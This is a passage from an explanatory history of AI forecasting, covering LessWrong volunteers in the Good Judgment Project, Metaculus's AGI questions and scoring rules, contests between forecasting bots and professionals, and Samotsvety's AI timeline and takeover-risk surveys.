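Hanson was meanwhile recruiting readers of Overcoming Bias for a rival team, DAGGRE, which paid active members $50 a month for about two hours' work. DAGGRE's consent form excluded anyone enrolled in another forecasting study funded by IARPA, so readers of both blogs had to choose one team. Some who chose DAGGRE may have joined Tetlock's project later, because it took in forecasters from the other teams at the start of the third year.

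The best evidence that a blog supplied superforecasters concerns Marginal Revolution, Cowen and Tabarrok's blog. In a note that Cowen published as *Philip Tetlock’s Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock thanked him for bringing in "many forecasters over the years", including some "supers". Tetlock had a reason to be generous, since the same note asked for more recruits, but he was in a position to know where his forecasters came from and had no need to mention superforecasters. Marginal Revolution's readers included many rationalists, but also many people with no interest in LessWrong.

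Publicity outside the blogs brought in other volunteers. Campbell (2015), an actuary, joined after a radio story about the project. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the IARPA programme had recruited more than 25,000 forecasters by the end of the tournament.

### How the LessWrong volunteers did

The most impressive report comes from the 2012 recruitment notice, *Test your forecasting ability, contribute to the science of human judgment*. The poster had come first in their experimental condition and joked that they planned to "regress towards the mean" the following year. They counted about 2,400 forecasters in eight conditions, which would make them the best of about 300. The 2014 paper gives an average of 177 forecasters per condition outside the prediction markets. Coming first in a group of either size is a very good result, though someone had to do so in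 every condition.

Some early claims of success were less reliable. One volunteer announced that he was leading with a Brier score of 0.18. Another replied that he was near the top of his own leaderboard with 0.19, but that a friend's leaderboard listed the friend and not him. They suspected that the researchers were inventing the rankings as part of the experiment. However, each condition had a separate leaderboard, so the two friends may have been in different conditions.

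Other volunteers reported more modest results. Gwern came 50th of 206 in one ranking. A volunteer who spent less than half an hour a week finished in the middle of his group, which he blamed on an unexpected terrorist attack. Another stayed in the best fifth of his group despite knowing little about world politics. One of his tactics was to wait, because IARPA often based its questions on dramatic news, and many of the crises cooled within weeks, after which the answer was easy to guess. He searched the news for signs of a referendum on Quebec's status by the end of 2014, found none, and immediately put the chance at 5%. He later cut it to zero.

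All these people chose to write about their results, and those who did badly had less reason to. The reports show that some LessWrong users forecast well, but they can't show that LessWrong users forecast better than the other volunteers, who were also unusually well educated and keen.

One of the 2011 volunteers was already keeping score of his forecasts before Tetlock's team asked him to. He found the project's website "somewhat similar to PredictionBook" and copied all his forecasts to PredictionBook so that they would not be held only on the project's site. The project also influenced writing on LessWrong, where in October 2012 a participant wrote a series of posts, *Raising the forecasting waterline*, that drew on his experience in the tournament.

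### Kokotajlo's review for AI Impacts

Four years after the tournament ended, Grace's group, AI Impacts, examined what its results meant for forecasting AI. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) drew on Tetlock's books, the academic papers and an interview with a superforecaster. Daniel Kokotajlo later became the lead author of *AI 2027*.

His shorter page of the same title, published by AI Impacts, ranks fifteen things associated with good forecasting by a rough mixture of their importance and his confidence in them. Past performance in the same broad field comes first, followed by making more predictions on the same question, spending longer thinking, working in a team, intelligence, and knowledge of the subject. The hour of training is seventh. The bottom five include precise probabilities, Bayesian reasoning and practice, all of which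 LessWrong had promoted for a decade.

That ranking fits Muehlhauser's guess that good forecasting depends on knowing the subject. But it doesn't show that LessWrong's favourite habits are useless. Everyone in the tournament had to state probabilities, so the researchers had no comparison group that didn't. The experiments also could not isolate the Bayesian reasoning that Yudkowsky's readers had been learning, since any forecaster who updates often and sensibly is doing something like it.

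Kokotajlo acknowledged the gap between the tournament and AI forecasting. Most of the tournament's questions concerned events less than a year away. Tetlock had found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and he saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed thought that steady trends, such as the falling price of computer hardware, were fairly easy to forecast, but that the arrival of new technologies was very hard to forecast.

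Kokotajlo still thought the lessons might carry over, because none of the advice was specific to politics or to short deadlines. Also, people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others, which suggested a general skill at finding the truth. Mellers and colleagues had checked this consistency by comparing people's scores across regions, question formats and durations.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a person who can forecast both Latin America and the eurozone has shown skill in only two areas of world politics, and even long questions in the first two years closed within 14 months. Kokotajlo also made a more cautious argument. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so even if the methods worked on AI only in the short term, they might give 300 days' warning of an important development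 instead of 100.

Kokotajlo was most enthusiastic about the "outside view", which means starting from how often similar things have happened before. Trained forecasters could tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best tag. Kokotajlo recognized that questions with an obvious set of precedents may be easier, but he still advised AI forecasters to use the outside view far more than came naturally.

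People disagree about which precedents apply to advanced AI. One forecaster may compare it with earlier computer technologies and another with the Industrial Revolution, and each can call the result the outside view. Two years later, Kokotajlo had concluded that the term had become so broad that it was doing more harm than good in his community, and he recommended that people stop using it.

Kokotajlo first wrote in the review that superforecasters' accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points. A reader pointed out that the loss was significant only when they rounded to the nearest 10. Rounding to the nearest 10 made no measurable difference for less skilled forecasters. Few people forecasting AI have a record that would justify the decimals in a p(doom) of 17.42%.

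Writing down probabilities did help Kokotajlo in one small way. While answering a series of Metaculus questions about different causes of human extinction, he noticed that his figures were going to add up to more than 100%, so he had to lower them all. He thought he would have missed the mistake without numbers.

### Alumni and readers

The tournament could have influenced AI forecasting through people who took part in it or through people who only read about it.

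Superforecasters later forecast AI, most visibly in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Tetlock helped to organise. Their accuracy on other questions was already on record, and being a superforecaster doesn't imply a connection with LessWrong. Among participants known from the blogs, Gwern is the clearest example of one who has also forecast AI, as his PredictionBook record shows, but he already had the habit of forecasting when he joined the project. Wildeford became a well-known forecaster of AI, but his advertising a tournament doesn't show that he learned his methods there. Matheny went on to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and then to run the RAND Corporation, where he works more on policy than on forecasts.

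Researchers also now use superforecasters as the standard for measuring AI forecasting systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system whose results on ForecastBench, a widely used test, were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

The influence on readers is easier to trace because they cite what they read. Kokotajlo's review relies on Tetlock's *Superforecasting* almost throughout, and his account of the tournament comes from books, papers and an interview rather than experience as a volunteer. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy also drew on the project's training study.

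## Metaculus and its two questions about AGI

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Gregory Laughlin, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, launched Metaculus in 2015 with Max Wainwright, a data scientist and former postdoctoral researcher. It is the site where Kokotajlo noticed that his extinction forecasts added up to more than 100%. A year before the launch, Aguirre had helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that he now runs. FLI tries to steer powerful technologies away from disaster, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

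He told Filan (2025), who hosts an AI safety podcast, that he started Metaculus partly to serve FLI. People who want to steer the future need some idea of what is likely to happen, how their actions would change it, and who is good at predicting it.

### Aguirre's reasons

Aguirre (2016), in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, imagines a worried scientist asking an expert how likely global warming is to turn the Earth into Venus. The expert doesn't think it's very likely. The scientist asks whether that means 0.0001%, 1% or 10%, and the expert repeats the answer. Aguirre complains that nobody can use this reply to decide how much to spend on the danger compared with nuclear war or an engineered virus. He wanted to break such risks into steps that people could forecast separately. For a nuclear war that begins in Estonia, for example, he would ask whether ethnic Russians will hold large protests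 there, whether NATO will send more troops if they do, and whether the violence will then turn into a military conflict.

Much of this would have been familiar to a LessWrong reader. The essay explains calibration, mentions effective altruists, and includes a superintelligent AI that turns people into paperclips, a variation on a thought experiment Yudkowsky's readers had discussed for years. The paperclips are weak evidence that Aguirre read the blogs, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* had brought them to a wide audience in 2014. The precedents he names are Wikipedia, Quora, Reddit and IARPA's tournament, and he credits the Good Judgment Project with showing that forecasting is a skill people can learn. FLI is a clearer link to the blogs. One of Aguirre's co-founders, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, has said that Yudkowsky's writing made him worry about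 AI.

The essay also illustrates the problem it describes. Aguirre uses the date of the next total solar eclipse over the United States as an example of something people can predict with extremely high confidence, but he gives the date as 14 August 2017 instead of 21 August.

Metaculus's early users made the same kind of mistake. Aguirre told Ronson in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming* that only 85% or 90% of the things they called 99% certain came true, although events they gave a 1% or 5% chance happened about as often as they expected. Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, from 2016, reports that in a review of more than 2,000 predictions, people who were 80% sure were right about eight times out of ten. Metaculus had about 1,300 registered users at the time.

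Aguirre told Ronson that if an AI catastrophe were a tenth as likely as a climate catastrophe, society should spend about a tenth as much on preventing it. After almost ten years of Metaculus, he was less hopeful about how useful such probabilities are. He told Filan that the site had been of surprisingly little use to FLI, because hardly any decision depends on whether an event is 70% or 80% likely. He made exceptions for the arrival of AGI and for the war in Ukraine, which Metaculus users had thought much more likely than most people did. Otherwise, he found it more useful to work out exactly what to ask.

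### How far the rationalists filled the site

Rationalists found Metaculus quickly. In 2016 a LessWrong user listed its top-rated questions and recommended the site as training. One of the questions was whether an AI would pass for human over 20 questions by 2017. Metaculus had also just accepted a question he wrote, on how many blood tests Theranos would get approved.

In 2017 Aguirre appeared with Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded the rationalist workshop organisation CFAR, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Art Of Predicting With Anthony Aguirre And Andrew Critch*, which covered how to predict AI. Aguirre has also explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username aaguirre, why gambling law makes prediction markets difficult in the United States. LessWrong's page about Metaculus lists effective altruism, the far future, AI and geopolitics among the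 forecasting site's main subjects.

Metaculus posted its two best-known questions about AGI in 2020. It received $300,000 from an effective altruist fund in 2021 and $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The movement's grants came too late to explain why the site asked about AGI, but they helped pay for the staff who later worked on AI.

Some Metaculus staff and users moved on to AI research. Tamay Besiroglu, who bet with Barnett on the seven milestones, announced the site's Bentham Prize in January 2020. It paid $300, $200 and $100 every two weeks for the most valuable contributions, and is named after a founder of utilitarianism, the philosophy closest to effective altruism. In 2022 Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, the research group that later analysed the Olympiad results, and Barnett also worked there. Deger Turan, the current chief executive of Metaculus, is also president of the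 AI Objectives Institute, according to the Consistently Candid podcast episode *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*.

These careers show that people moved between the rationalist community, Metaculus and AI research, but not what share of ordinary users came from LessWrong. People can register under any name, and a physicist who joined after reading *Science News* looks the same as a rationalist who joined after reading a blog. The safest conclusion is that physicists built the site, and the rationalist community supplied some of its keenest question writers and, in time, much of its funding.

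### Points for being right

Metaculus pays its forecasters in points. On a yes-or-no question, its "baseline" score compares a forecaster with someone who says 50%. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 either way. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores about 68 if it happens and loses about 132 if it does not, because *p* is then only 20%. If 80% is what the person really believes, they expect to gain

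0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 ≈ 28 points

Exaggerating to 95% could win them 93 points, but they would lose 332 if they were wrong, and their expected gain would fall to about 8. The rule is therefore proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The Brier score limits the penalty for a single mistake, whereas here the loss grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

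The site averages this score over the whole time that a question is open, so an early forecast counts as much as a late one. On the Metaculus question *By July 1, 2016 will a 'biohacker' create a new life form*, the community's final forecast was 11%, and no biohacker created one. A forecaster who had said 11% from the first day would have scored 83. The community scored 10.5, so for much of that period it must have given a much higher probability or had no forecast. A second measure, the "peer" score, compares forecasters with one another.

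These points hold forecasters accountable when they answer many questions that settle quickly. Aguirre told Ronson that Metaculus would be accountable because the site would check "again and again and again" what had happened, but it can check the arrival of AGI only once. The weaker of the two AGI questions is formally open until 1 January 2200, so forecasters who want points sooner will spend their time on other questions.

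### Weakly general AI

Aguirre, who appears on the site as "Anthony", opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020 under the title *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known*. He began from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers ranged from about 2040 to well past 2100, and wrote that it would be nice to narrow the range. To qualify as weakly general, a system must meet four conditions, and he thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet them all.

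The first is to pass a Turing test reliably, meaning that judges who converse with the system by typing can't tell it from a human. Aguirre specified the kind of test a program had to pass to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. No program ever won that medal.

The next requirement is a score of at least 90% on a large set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Researchers gave both versions the same grammar so that a program would need some common sense to tell what the pronoun refers to.

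The third condition is scoring higher than 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which took 600 points out of 800 in 2016. The system has to work from pictures of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. The standard is slightly odd because three quarters of students miss it, although the task is supposed to be easy for typical graduates.

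Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Most Atari games reward a beginner's lucky moves, but in this one the player has to climb down ladders, get past a skull and reach a key before scoring, so a program that learns by trial and error may play for a very long time without any sign of progress.

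A single system has to do all this. Aguirre wrote that it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing a game. He meant to exclude a separate chatbot, exam solver and game player bundled together.

The question can resolve through a demonstration or through a confident and credible statement from a system's developers that it could meet the conditions. If people dispute the result, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choosing vote. He has since become the head of an organisation that campaigns for a pause in AGI development, so he might one day vote on whether AGI has arrived while publicly campaigning on whether to build it. The question resolves to the date when the developers first described the system in public, even if the judges decide much later, so a forecaster can reasonably give some probability to past dates.

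The four tests all came from outside LessWrong, from a chatbot prize, academic research on language, a college admissions exam and the video games that AI laboratories used as benchmarks.

### Barnett's harder version

Barnett's question followed on 23 August 2020. Its conditions need only be "completable by at least some humans", which sets a much higher bar for the AI than Aguirre's typical graduate. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money site Manifold, his Turing test lasts two hours, participants can send each other pictures and audio files as well as text, and organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions.

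The system must also answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Barnett and Besiroglu later used in their bet, and average 90% overall. It must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding test APPS at the first attempt, and control a robot that can assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. As with Aguirre's question, a single unified system must meet all the conditions.

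The two-hour test probably draws on a bet made outside the rationalist community. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made the first wager on Long Bets, about whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules also give each judge two hours with each candidate. The bet was famous among people who forecast AI, though the match in length could be a coincidence.

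APPS came out in 2021, months after people had begun forecasting on Barnett's question, so the question's terms must have changed while it was open. The earliest forecasts are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

Barnett returned to the Turing test in 2022 with a separate Metaculus question about when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" one. The adjectives rule out passing in a brief chat, or with judges who don't know what machines are bad at or aren't really trying to catch them. The new question has no exam, video game or model car, so it covers one ability that people care about instead of a set of abilities meant to represent generality.

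### Two years away

In early 2020 the community's median for Aguirre's question was around 2051. The Decoder later reported that it had reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier. After that it began to move in the other direction. These are the medians that Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and later pages on the site displayed:

| When | Aguirre's question | Barnett's question |
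|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

Metaculus listed the two questions together in the second half of 2026. Neither had resolved, and 1,800 people were forecasting on Aguirre's and 1,900 on Barnett's. Barnett's was still open in early December, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

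From December 2024 to June 2026, weakly general AI was always about two years away. That looks like a crowd that keeps putting off its prediction, but some drift of this kind is what a consistent forecaster should show. It is the effect Gwern described, in which each month without AGI uses up some of the probability. In December 2024 the community gave a 25% chance to dates before 10 September 2025, 50% to dates before 11 December 2026, and 75% to dates before 5 October 2029. Suppose the probability was spread evenly between those dates. By 23 June 2026, with nothing resolved, the share used up was

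25% + (9.4 months / 15.0 months) × 25% ≈ 41%

The midpoint of the remaining 59% is 41% + 59% / 2, or about 70% of the way through the original distribution, which falls around March 2029. Someone who had learned only that AGI had not arrived would have moved their median to roughly that date. The median that Metaculus displayed in June 2026 was nine months earlier. Assuming an even spread probably exaggerates the shift, since people tend to put more weight on the nearer part of a range, but the community had clearly not become much more pessimistic. Earlier figures in the series fit the same pattern, including the median of May 2027 that Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed in July 2025.

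The passage of time explains less of the change in Barnett's question. Its median date shifted more than three years later between February and October 2025, then moved earlier again. The December 2026 forecast of April 2030 is eleven days later than the one from nearly two years before in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Users can list "key factors" next to a question and vote on them, but these do little to explain such swings. For example, the factor with the second most votes on Aguirre's question in October 2025 was an AI becoming a student at an art university in Vienna.

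The range is also very wide, which the median alone does not show. In the second half of 2026, forecasters on Barnett's question together put a 50% probability on dates between March 2028 and October 2036, 25% on earlier dates, and 25% on later ones.

### What readers took the dates to mean

The Decoder described Aguirre's question as a forecast of "weak human-like AI", though a program that passes the SAT, resolves pronouns and plays an old video game is human-like only in a loose sense. Aguirre told Filan that many people in AI take the site's AGI dates seriously because Metaculus has a track record. That record comes from other questions. Aguirre also said that a date of 2030 instead of 2035 makes quite a big difference to the work AI safety researchers consider.

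People betting on the exact terms read them differently. When the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. The traders gave it a 29% chance at one point, and one of them explained a bet on "no" by citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. That trader could have made the same bet while expecting AI to improve very quickly, because the condition stays unmet until someone teaches such a system to play the 1984 game, and AI companies have little reason to do that with their best model.

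The limit on SAT exams may be an even bigger obstacle. Companies train language models on much of the public internet, which includes far more than ten practice papers. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) listed OpenAI's result of 97.6% for its model GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Such a model can clearly do school mathematics, but whether it satisfies Aguirre's third condition depends on how many SAT papers were in its training data.

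That September also showed why the fine print is useful. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test. Under Aguirre's rules, a developer can settle the question by stating that the system meets the four conditions, but not by making a general remark about a new era.

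Others worry that the terms are too easy. Traders in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* bet on whether its creator will feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that eventually resolves Barnett's question. The creator was concerned that a rigid model could pass every test without being able to develop any new ability for itself. Traders gave a 76% chance that the question would turn out too weak, but only a handful of people had bet, with small amounts of play money. The outcome also depends on one person's feelings about a system that does not exist yet.

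Any flaw in the definitions also affects other forecasts, because Metaculus has a set of questions about what happens after AGI. In the second half of 2026 its users expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. They also expected the world economy to be growing by about 7% a year five years after AGI, though only 35 people had made a forecast on that question. If a laboratory met the conditions by training a model on an Atari game, Metaculus would count the time to superintelligence from that date, even though nothing important had changed.

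One of these questions is whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and 168 people together gave it a 1% chance. The scoring rule fails here because nobody can collect points if humanity is extinct. Caplan had to pay Yudkowsky in advance for the same reason. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% would therefore score best by answering 0%. The forecasters may still believe the 1% figure, since points are worth little, but the site gives nobody a reason to report a higher one.

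### The record on AI

Nobody can yet score the AGI forecasts properly, but some of the medians have passed. The community at different times gave even odds to weakly general AI arriving by October 2025 and by January 2026. The question had not resolved by either date, and in early December 2026 the median from two years earlier, 11 December 2026, was days away. The three medians shouldn't be counted as separate failures, because they concern one event and many of the same people made them. A forecaster who gives even odds should also be too early half the time, and a later ruling could in principle backdate the answer. Within those limits, the medians suggest that people underestimated how long it would take for anyone to satisfy the question's particular terms. The crowd had similarly been too confident that a model would soon satisfy Chen's graders in Alexander's image bet.

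Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who co-founded a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, found that his own forecasts were also too slow. He did not assess Metaculus, so his results don't show whether its users made the same errors as superforecasters. They do show that superforecasters' good record on world politics, which earned them their title, did little to keep them from misjudging AI.

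A forecaster can underestimate AI and still predict too early a date on Metaculus. They may fail to foresee both that models will do research-level mathematics by 2026 and that nobody will bother to get one through *Montezuma's Revenge*. Neither mistake is visible in a single date for "AGI", and if the two roughly cancel out, the forecast will look good for the wrong reasons.

### Professionals against bots

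The clearest measurement of AI on Metaculus comes from a contest in which AI systems do the forecasting. The site pays a team of ten professional forecasters with strong records to answer the same questions as automated bots. Organisers then combine the forecasts of the ten best bots and score them against the combined forecast of the professionals. A negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores per question for each season so far:

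| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, including both 2025 seasons. The bots then closed almost all of that gap within a year.

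The best individual human forecasters are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot over the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score. All 274 together scored −12.08, so the usual advantage of a crowd disappears when most of its members are weak forecasters or make the same mistakes.

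Bots have also done well in the site's open competition, the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks language models are now close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't. He works with a company that builds such a bot, but he treats the Cup as an exhibition match rather than a strict comparison. He attributes the bots' success to the amount of research they can do. One of them read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question, and he estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

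In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He is glad to depend less on prediction markets and Metaculus, which he thinks cover too few questions and too often settle them on technicalities. He first wants to know whether the bots can handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Aguirre had wanted such forecasts when he started Metaculus, so that FLI could learn what effects its own actions might have.

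## From Samotsvety to AI 2027

Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone, including people who spend a minute on a question. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland built Samotsvety, a much smaller group, and mostly invited people who had already forecast well elsewhere. Lifland later went from forecasting tournaments to full-time work on AI, and wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Alexander and two others.

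### A team on Foretell

Samotsvety's reputation began on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site about technology and security where its three founders competed as a team from 2020. Matheny, the official behind IARPA's tournament, was also behind this site, which his think tank ran at Georgetown University. It was later renamed INFER and now belongs to RAND, which Matheny went on to run.

Samotsvety publishes its scores beside those of its rivals:

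| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | The site's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The scores compare a team's Brier scores with those of other forecasters, and a more negative number is better. The 2021 figure must be a total over many questions, not an average, because no Brier score is above 2. A team could therefore extend its lead by answering more questions as well as by answering them better, but it couldn't get that far below zero without repeatedly beating the other forecasters.

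The individual rankings are less clear. The team's summary lists its members as fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020, but Lifland's profile on the same page lists him as first in both seasons.

Results from Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, are easier to interpret because they come with a median for comparison. On the scale from 0 to 2, Yagudin scored 0.185 against a median of 0.275, Sempere 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland 0.23 against 0.301. Their error was about a quarter to a third below the median. Samotsvety also mentions that it reached fourth place on a betting site because of one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine, so that rank is weak evidence of calibration.

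The founders later invited people with very strong records and sensible comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open, with a few from INFER and Metaculus. They found some others through social connections, which Samotsvety says made the group more skewed towards effective altruism. Eight of the sixteen people it profiles are superforecasters. The group seems to have gained introductions and an audience through the movement, but its members showed their skill on sites that had grown out of Matheny's and Tetlock's work.

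### Eleven forecasts of an AI takeover

In 2022, Lifland reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill about our duties to future generations. He wrote that he had expected Samotsvety's members to be very sceptical of an AI takeover, but that almost all of them gave it at least a 5% chance by 2070. Wildeford, who had once recruited LessWrong users for the Good Judgment Project, asked for the group's figures. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, asked three more questions. Lifland surveyed the members and published the results in September.

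For each question he dropped the highest and the lowest forecast, converted the others to odds and took their geometric mean. Suppose the remaining forecasts are 5%, 20% and 60%. Their odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5, and the cube root of the product is

(0.053 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27, or a probability of about 21%

An ordinary average would give 28%. Lifland's method is equivalent to averaging the forecasts on the decibel scale that Yudkowsky explained in 2008, although statisticians use it too.

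| Question | All 11 members | The 5 who were not highly engaged effective altruists before joining | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% and 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45% and 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% and 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% and 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% and 80% |

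The first two rows assume that no other catastrophe comes first. "AGI" here means AI that changes the world about as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human workers would.

The five members in the third column were slightly more confident than the full group that advanced AI would arrive this century, but they thought a catastrophe much less likely. Ties to effective altruism seem to have been linked more to fear of AI than to expecting it early. With only eleven people, this pattern could be due to chance, and several of the five had become more involved in the movement since joining the group.

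The disagreement within the group is more revealing than the averages. Its members had been accurate about elections and wars, but they didn't reach similar answers about AI. The most worried member's odds of a takeover were about 350 times the least worried member's, although both had been selected as good forecasters and had probably read much the same material. Most members had at least read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks. Those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland's estimate was 35%, and he thought further reflection could move it to anywhere between 10% and 90%.

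Lifland also ranked the forecasters he would trust on AI risk if he had to defer to someone. He put Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra first because they seemed to have great judgment and had spent a lot of time on the subject. Samotsvety came second and a group of superforecasters third. He gave little weight to Metaculus, guessing that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report. Lifland had one of the best tournament records in the world, yet he ranked long study of the subject above such a record. The weakness of his list is that nobody's judgment about AI takeover has been tested against events.

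### An update for Epoch

In January 2023, Epoch AI was preparing a review of AI timelines and asked Samotsvety for new forecasts. Eight members responded, and *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) gives their forecasts both individually and combined. The average chance of AGI by 2030 was 31%, with individual forecasts ranging from 20% to 40%. Members' median dates for AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

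This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The group based this definition on a Metaculus question, and the one Barnett wrote in 2022 also requires an adversarial test. In this case, Metaculus's wording did spread to Samotsvety, and from there to Epoch's review. Samotsvety told its members to follow the spirit of the definition rather than the letter. This avoids ruling out an AI that can do everything except play *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it leaves some doubt about what each person was forecasting.

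The group described its September figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, but the near-term change was larger than that. In September, members gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042, and four months later they gave it about even odds by 2041. The definitions differ, so some of the change may come from the wording. Members also said they had spent more time with the latest AI systems, seen Microsoft negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI, and shifted from relying on general base rates towards imagining progress year by year.

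Atkinson refitted the individual forecasts with a different method for Epoch AI's review and got a median of 2043, so the result did not depend much on how the forecasts were combined. Epoch rated Samotsvety's timelines the best of the judgment-based forecasts it reviewed. It based this rating on how the group made its forecasts, since no outcome was available.

The group warned alongside its forecasts that its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months (Samotsvety, 2023). Its members could learn from their errors on such questions, but a forecast for 2100 will resolve too late to improve the next one. One member had given 81% to a particular outcome in a US Supreme Court case and was wrong. In a post-mortem that Samotsvety published, he refused to blame bad luck, because a forecaster who always does so can never be wrong, and traced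 the error partly to a base rate that was not specific enough.

### "What 2026 looks like"

While Samotsvety was winning its second season on Foretell, Kokotajlo was writing a forecast in a form that no tournament would accept. He had reviewed the Good Judgment Project for AI Impacts two years earlier. In August 2021 he posted on LessWrong *What 2026 looks like*, a history of the next five years written as though they had already happened. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026.

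A story of this kind is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,500. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had never been confident of every detail (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). Kokotajlo's essay has no Brier score, so graders have to judge how close each claim came.

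Kokotajlo and Collier went through it year by year:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write "notes to self" before answering, then work in "bureaucracies" of many agents | Right, and close to the dates he gave |
| Companies spend over $100 million on training by 2023 and earn it back within a year or so | Right |
| 2026 is the year of the AI assistant | Right |
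| AI companies learn to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Wrong: they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research |
| New factories relieve the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into separate ideological systems | Mostly wrong |

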